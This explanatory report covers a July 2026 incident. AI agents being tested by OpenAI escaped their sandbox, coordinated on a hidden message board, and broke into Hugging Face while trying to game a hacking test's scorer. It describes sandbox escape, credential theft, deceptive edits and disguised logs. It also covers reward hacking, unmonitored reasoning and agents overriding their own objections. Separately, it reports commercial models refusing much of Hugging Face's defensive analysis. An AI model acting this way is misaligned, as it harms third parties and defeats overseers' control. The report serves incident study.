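# The Hugging Face attack as an AI warning shot, and whether such incidents bring AI developers closer to agreeing on pace

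## What was the Hugging Face attack, and when did it happen?

The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills. Without instructions from any human, they got out of OpenAI's closed test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

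The attack happened during a debate over whether AI companies can slow down together. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers accepted that no company can realistically slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) focuses on the same problem. If the signers are right, it matters not only how the embarrassed company responds to an incident but also whether the incident changes what rivals will do jointly, which is harder to establish.

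The dates given for the attack, all in July 2026, differ because they mark different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes the agents' movement through other companies' machines to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models as the attacker.

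### What Hugging Face is and why anyone would attack it

Hugging Face began in New York in 2016 as the maker of a chatbot app for teenagers. It later became the place where much of the AI field shares its work. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the site as a collection of repositories where users publish models, datasets and demonstration programs. A repository is a folder that keeps a history of every change. A model here is a set of files containing the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a suitable computer can download and run. A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing models.

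The site is large and has grown quickly. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies used it.

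Hugging Face's size alone would attract intruders, but its users' credentials are probably a stronger draw. Programs log in to Hugging Face with access tokens, which work like passwords. Anyone holding a token with write access can change the files in its owner's repository, which other people may then download and trust. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that in December 2023 the firm Lasso Security found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens, which put 723 organisations at risk, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents.

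Hugging Face also has a weakness that an ordinary file store lacks. Its servers process datasets uploaded by strangers, and some datasets include code or configuration that the servers act on. A malicious dataset can therefore make a server run an attacker's code. Hugging Face's 16 July notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reports that the attacker got in this way, using a dataset that exploited two flaws in the processing software.

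According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold models, datasets and solutions related to the test they were taking. A criminal would more likely have wanted credentials to sell or a way to reach the site's users. In early 2026, for example, hackers used the platform to spread Android malware.

### The leak of May 2024

An earlier, smaller breach of Hugging Face is often mentioned alongside the July 2026 attack. The main source on the earlier breach is the company's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), a short notice dated 31 May. Earlier that week, staff had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of the site where users build and run small applications. These applications often have to log in to other services, and Spaces stores the tokens and keys they use as "secrets". Hugging Face suspected that the intruder had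 accessed some of these secrets.

The company revoked some of the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners. It advised users to replace any key or token they had, brought in outside forensic specialists, and reported the breach to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

Hugging Face did not say who the intruder was, how they got in, how many secrets they might have seen, or whether anybody had used one. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* gives the number of affected users and applications as unconfirmed, and TechTarget had received no reply to its questions when it published. Hugging Face promised to keep investigating but does not appear to have released any findings since.

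After the attack, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made it easier to trace who did what. It put the secrets in Spaces under a key management service, which controls the encryption keys that protect stored data. It also improved its ability to spot leaked tokens and cancel them before anyone complained. "Fine-grained" tokens became the default. These open only the resources their owner selects, so a thief gets less from stealing one. The company planned to retire the older, broader tokens once the new ones could do everything they did.

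The May 2024 leak was an ordinary security breach, and nobody has reported an AI attacker. Its only connection to AI is Hugging Face's business. The leak is therefore irrelevant to whether AI systems are escaping their developers' control, and the warning-shot debate concerns only the July 2026 incident.

The two incidents are easy to confuse because Hugging Face's notices of 2024 and 2026 follow much the same form, with unauthorised access, cancelled tokens, outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement. But in the later notice, Hugging Face attributed the whole intrusion, from end to end, to an autonomous AI agent system. The OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets*, an entry that software wrote for the organisation's AI incident monitor, adds to the confusion by classing the 2024 leak as an "AI Incident" on the ground that the platform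 hosts AI applications and manages their credentials. That criterion is broad enough that it could cover crimes in which AI played no part. The OECD warns readers not to take such entries as its official view.

In a separate episode on 26 May 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in one of its research workloads found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository; one agent then built a small relay for web traffic in Spaces. Like the 2024 leak, this episode happened in May and involved tokens and Spaces, but this time AI agents were responsible. OpenAI has found no evidence linking it to the intrusion that Hugging Face announced in July.

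### The terms of the debate

An *agent* is an AI model that has tools and works through a task over many steps, deciding at each step what to do next. While a chatbot might explain how to find a flaw in a program, an agent with a command line can look for the flaw, write code to exploit it, run the code, read the error message and try again. Each agent is a separate run of a model, so one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 700 agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the nonprofit AI evaluator produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI traces the intrusion to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

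Developers usually confine such agents to a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a model editing a PowerPoint file on a virtual computer in the cloud, with limits on what the model's code can access. A sandbox is seldom completely sealed, because agents need some things from outside. OpenAI's agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, and in July 2026 they used flaws in that service to get out of the sandbox.

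The agents were in the sandbox for an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. This one, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and has to exploit it and retrieve a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the July agents without some of the protections it puts around its public products. That choice is defensible, because protections that block hacking would make the test a poor measure of hacking ability.

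Unlike an evaluation, which only measures a model, *reinforcement learning* changes it. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designers intended it. OpenAI recalls a well-known case from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. The prototype behind most of the July attack had gone into reinforcement learning in May and June 2026, shortly before the evaluation.

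Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from their *chain of thought*, the notes a model writes as it works toward an answer or action. When one agent found that others had set up a place to exchange messages, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR had about 1,300 transcripts with these notes in raw form. The notes let an investigator see what an agent was considering before it acted, which a log of commands would not show.

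A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose employees signed the July statement. Hugging Face mainly distributes models that others have made, so it was a bystander when its systems were breached during an OpenAI test in July 2026. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

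A *warning shot* is an incident that does limited harm but visibly shows a much larger danger. On 26 August, OpenAI applied the phrase to the July attack, describing it as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The intrusion was serious, since the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to users was small by comparison. According to Elastic, a security software company that cites Hugging Face's later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking exercises, in five datasets. The label is a judgement about what the attack foreshadows, so someone can accept every fact about July 2026 and still reject it.

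The last term is *pacing agreement*, a commitment by two or more developers to limit how fast they advance AI, on stated conditions. Five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California proposed one in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, dated 3 September 2026 (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. The cooperation would last until work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. The lawmakers did not specify what the companies would limit or how anyone would measure it.

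The word "pacing" is also used more loosely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, uses it for steps the company took by itself. OpenAI had halted some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was unilateral, as OpenAI's rivals had not promised to do the same.

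## How did the attack of July 2026 unfold?

The attack of July 2026 grew out of behaviour that began inside OpenAI's research systems in the spring. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, whose findings the security company CrowdStrike helped to check. Hugging Face's own records cover the part of the attack that touched its servers. There is much less outside evidence about who inside OpenAI knew what before July. METR and Redwood Research focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's investigation process. OpenAI's account of its missed warnings is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company, but it may not be complete.

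### Missed warnings, May to July

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The task was impossible without internet access, which the agent did not have, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept going and tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, the package service. The attack failed, but the agent wrote a file to the service during the attempt.

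On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory for any other agent: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, so the notes became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. The agents could read and write in Artifactory without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

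Also on 13 May, an agent looking for the missing protein file used someone's exposed Hugging Face token to search for it on the site. OpenAI disclosed that search in August. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that the agents had done more than search. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports evidence that they took over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for a way in. They found no sign that the probing had worked, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack. OpenAI said its August report had already covered the event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what it described.

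By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. The first known warning came around the same time, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

On 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read the messages earlier models had left. The software developer Simon Willison reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which he compiled from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model was probably the prototype that later led the attack, since OpenAI describes the prototype in similar terms.

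On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for open entry points. Staff traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. But the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

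This missed chance is the hardest to excuse because the responders in June had correctly identified the main features of the problem, while the team in May might have taken what it saw for an isolated oddity. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. Perhaps a port sweep looked normal in a test of hacking ability, where agents are supposed to attack things.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had administrator control. They took the service down, withdrew the shared login and rebuilt the system. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios'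 *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and it resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board, but OpenAI has since acknowledged that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. The leaders therefore treated the episode as an ordinary compromise of one piece of software. They closed the route the agents had used, but the agents were still inclined to look for another.

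OpenAI was already running automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but not on these evaluations. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because during the investigation OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wondered why leading AI companies did not analyse their agents' logs, which he said "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (Fortune, 2026).

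### From OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face's servers

The fix held for about two days. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached the public internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory. By that afternoon they had set up a new message board.

On 9 July the agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application hosted CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym, and one agent searched it for a solution to its task. It found nothing useful, but the agents kept the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. That evening they also found a leaked login for an account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and used the account to store credentials and attack files. On 10 July they discovered the 14 working Hugging Face credentials.

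The intrusion itself began at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when a malicious dataset caused one of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service, to return internal settings and credentials. Less than half an hour later, credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud services were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could pick them up. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time.

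The agents then gained full control of at least one production machine, and by early on 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. OpenAI says they went from running code on a single server to this wider access in under 13 hours.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the models carried out in hours an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI's figure supports the claim that the attack took hours if it is counted from 11 July, but the agents had spent the previous three days preparing. The comparison with a human hacker is the sources' estimate.

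During the rest of the weekend the agents collected credentials and private data. Late on 12 July they entered Hugging Face's internal network, and shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 July they were copying its source code. Later that day they altered a private code repository and submitted a draft change to the company's software. The draft never reached the live site. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14.

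Most of what the agents tried failed, according to the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on Hugging Face's own reconstruction. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also noticed that the agents were somewhat cautious. Whenever they issued a cloud command that could have destroyed something, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

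### The extent of the damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials for databases, cloud accounts, source code, the internal network and the company's messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. The credentials were probably the most dangerous thing they took, because each could have given access to another system. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and fixed the flaws that had let the agents in. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their own access tokens.

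Customers lost comparatively little. According to the Hugging Face timeline that Schneier quotes, the agents read the five datasets connected with hacking exercises and some operational records about searches. They downloaded a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes. They also reposted some of the private data in public datasets on the site, in one case after encrypting it.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. This matters more than the number of servers, because a corrupted model or package could have spread to many other companies. Hugging Face announced the finding on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended and before it had finished assessing the damage. In its later timeline, the company reported no wider effect on customers' models or packages. However,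 the agents used public datasets on the site to pass commands and stolen data to one another.

On 28 July OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials during the attack to enter one account on each of four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The models also used public web tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages, without breaking into them.

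Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had hacked a customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The customer had left an application open to the internet without requiring a login. Hugging Face then amended its report to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was intact.

Besides the four accounts, OpenAI mentioned a few more that its models had entered during other evaluations. Outside researchers later linked its agents to activity on a disused German wiki and on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned of their AI's role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

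Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended, agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios pointed out. In a separate test that day, agents running on a third model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

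### How Hugging Face caught and analysed the attack

Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI. Its security system uses language models to pick out the alerts that matter from a constant stream of mostly harmless ones. Several signals that matched one another revealed the intrusion. The agents had struck over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the response had been slower than the company wanted.

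While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's team recovered some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal. The team matched them with records from its servers to work out what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched. The first analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read quickly. Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the sequence of events and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

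Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. Its staff had to send the models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked these because the filters could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but in late July it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported.

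The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no outside provider could block the team's requests. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the attack code that the agents had encrypted. Running it in-house also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the logs, which contained stolen credentials, to another company.

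Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American company's AI attacked another American company, and a Chinese model helped in the defence. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, but the model could have come from any country. The company advised defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack, and added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

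The filters had a reasonable purpose, since a real attacker might well send the same material. Another remedy is for providers to vet security teams and give them access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the attack. OpenAI had turned off its usual filters for the test, so the attacking agents worked without the kind of restriction that delayed the investigators.

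### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the intrusion became public, but only as a customer worried that the attacker might have reached its data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that evening, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored at Organization 1 and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI now had strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack, and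 it publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

Journalists reported part of this sequence before OpenAI did. People familiar with the investigation claimed to Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 25 July 2026). Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI did not realise its agent was the source until after Hugging Face's announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

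OpenAI's August report supports the claim about the delay. The FBI's role is harder to confirm. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not name the agencies, and the FBI declined to comment to Fortune.

### Where OpenAI's July and August accounts differ

On 21 July, OpenAI first attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It did not say whether either model led the attack, and the word "pre-release" suggested that the second was due for public release. On 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the unnamed model was the internal research prototype. The August report then identified the prototype as the main driver of the attack and described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the earlier description, because one model can be more capable than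 another of similar size.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller but not trivial part. One of its agents repeated another agent's attack method and ran code on a different Hugging Face server. Others copied or read small amounts of private data.

The number of models was also unclear at first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune in July that a combination of "different models" was involved and that the company had mentioned two of them, which left open whether there were more. According to the August report, two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Astra-related model appears only in the separate breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

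A larger difference concerns what OpenAI knew. In its July statement, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the suspicious activity internally. The alert came six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended and concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, but a reader of the statement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack as it happened. OpenAI also left out the message board, which it described at Black Hat on 5 August. The internal team's observation in late May and the alert of 27 June became public in the August report.

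Some revision was unsurprising, since OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary. The new details about missed warnings made the company look worse, so it had little reason to invent them. The emphasis on an unreleased prototype is more convenient for OpenAI, because it somewhat distances the attack from a product already on sale. The August report still does not include the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) observed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

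## Why did the agents attack, and how well is that known?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass ExploitGym, a hacking test that gave many of them unsolvable tasks. They had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. Most of them seem to have gone into Hugging Face's systems to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get those answers accepted. This account of their motives comes mainly from METR and Redwood Research, which studied the notes the agents wrote as they worked. Why the models tended to act this way is less certain, because the evidence about their training comes only from OpenAI.

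### From an impossible task to an attack

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions built ExploitGym from real weaknesses in popular software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave them feedback and helped run it (Willison, 2026). Each task names the weakness the agent has to use. But some real weaknesses are useless to an attacker, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones. According to METR, the test's builders estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

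The agent that started the main message board on 8 July had one of these tasks. The faulty part of its target program produced output that the rest of the program ignored, so exploiting the fault could never reveal the flag. After working this out, the agent posted a request for ideas, which other agents soon found.

Agents with tasks like this dominated the board. OpenAI found that before the incident none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks may be possible, and the builders' estimate suggests that more than 198 tasks are impossible. Perhaps models had sometimes solved a supposedly impossible task by reaching the right flag in a way the builders did not intend.

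OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board. Even so, most agents never reached it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, some with enough budget to run for days, and about 1,200 used the main board.

The models rarely gave up, partly because of their training. OpenAI had built the research prototype behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI's training had also rewarded some cheating. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent took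 administrator control of its computer, changed the time and again received a reward.

Rewards like these make similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often as the run went on. This makes a link with the July attack plausible, but OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". A firmer answer would require training a similar model without these rewards and comparing the two.

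The habit of contacting other agents probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool. During training, some agents that lacked the tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and agents that found the notes realised that other agents were present. OpenAI believes the models were generalising from tasks in which collaboration had helped. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

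Once agents could communicate, they also took on one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed such requests, but METR did not have the scope to investigate this.

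### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Three people could not read that much in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

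About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence behind these counts is fairly complete. To check it, the investigators had their AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and a sender for six more. For the first two visits, OpenAI had provided only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and the investigators could not tell how sophisticated the coordination had been. They pressed for a broader set, which OpenAI supplied for the third visit.

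### Were the agents after the answers?

Early accounts treated the attack as a theft of test answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it that way in July, as did The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The broadcaster KQED reported OpenAI's explanation that the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, gave a looser explanation in a post that Common Dreams quoted, saying the model "wanted to do well on an exam".

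Wildeford's version has held up better, because the agents already had the answers. According to METR, they had worked out within four hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent obtained the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. An agent with an impossible task could never pass that check honestly, so the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face of other models' attempts that would show how the scorer worked, and some guessed that part of it might run there.

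The agents were wrong about the second check. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

To find out why agents joined in, METR had an AI analyse the transcripts of 100 that did so during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives:

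| Motive in the agent's notes | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This is fairly weak evidence that most attackers were seeking the scoring method, because the classifications cover a single hour and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The two motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

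The order of events is better evidence. The agents could produce the flags about two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a search for answers cannot explain most of what they did. METR sounded more confident when it told Forlini that the scorer was "the main reason" for the attack. In its accounts of 26 August, OpenAI accepts in the blog post that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer, but still describes them in the technical report as looking for solutions.

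The attack is more worrying if the agents were learning to fool the scorer, because that could undermine the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe, whereas stealing answers spoils one test result. Some agents also tried to disguise the records of their actions, though their notes suggest they were trying to deceive the automated scorer and very rarely considered deceiving people.

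All these conclusions assume that the agents' notes accurately describe their reasons for acting. The notes are the best available evidence of motive, but a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

### Agents that refused

Some agents declined to take part. One saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another recognised an upload as malicious and decided to avoid it.

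Other agents had odd limits on what they would do. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and later opened the way into the company's servers.

Ethical objections seldom changed what the agents did. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Agents that refused to take part did nothing to end the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some noted that they had no way to reach one, but they did not look for a way.

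### How far the evidence can be trusted

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. These did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

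OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Shortly before this investigation began, METR had published its own standard for such work. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It also saw value in removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing, and they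 did not examine its training.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst created another problem, because agents running on the same model had joined the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

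Critics argue that this investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the questions, could edit the answers, and will decide whether METR gets access after the next incident. They say the company gained a reputation for openness while keeping investigators away from awkward subjects, such as the agents' break-ins to its own systems. They also object that using one of the models involved as an analyst would fail completely if the models were covering for one another. Some want the law to give outside investigators access after a serious incident, whether or not the company agrees.

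METR accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. But it stands by its conclusions and considers the exercise an excellent precedent. It took no payment beyond the computing credits, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when their evidence was insufficient. Platformer points out that OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily and did not have to make so much public.

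The critics are right that the investigation was not fully independent, but this is more reason to worry about what METR left out than to doubt what it reported. Its main findings embarrass OpenAI, and its explanation of the attack differs from the one in the company's technical report. There is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July, but outsiders have much less evidence of where the behaviour came from or how much further it might have gone.

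### Misaligned agents or a badly run test?

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned, meaning contrary to what OpenAI intended. The test instructions support this description, since they told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and several wrote that it was not.

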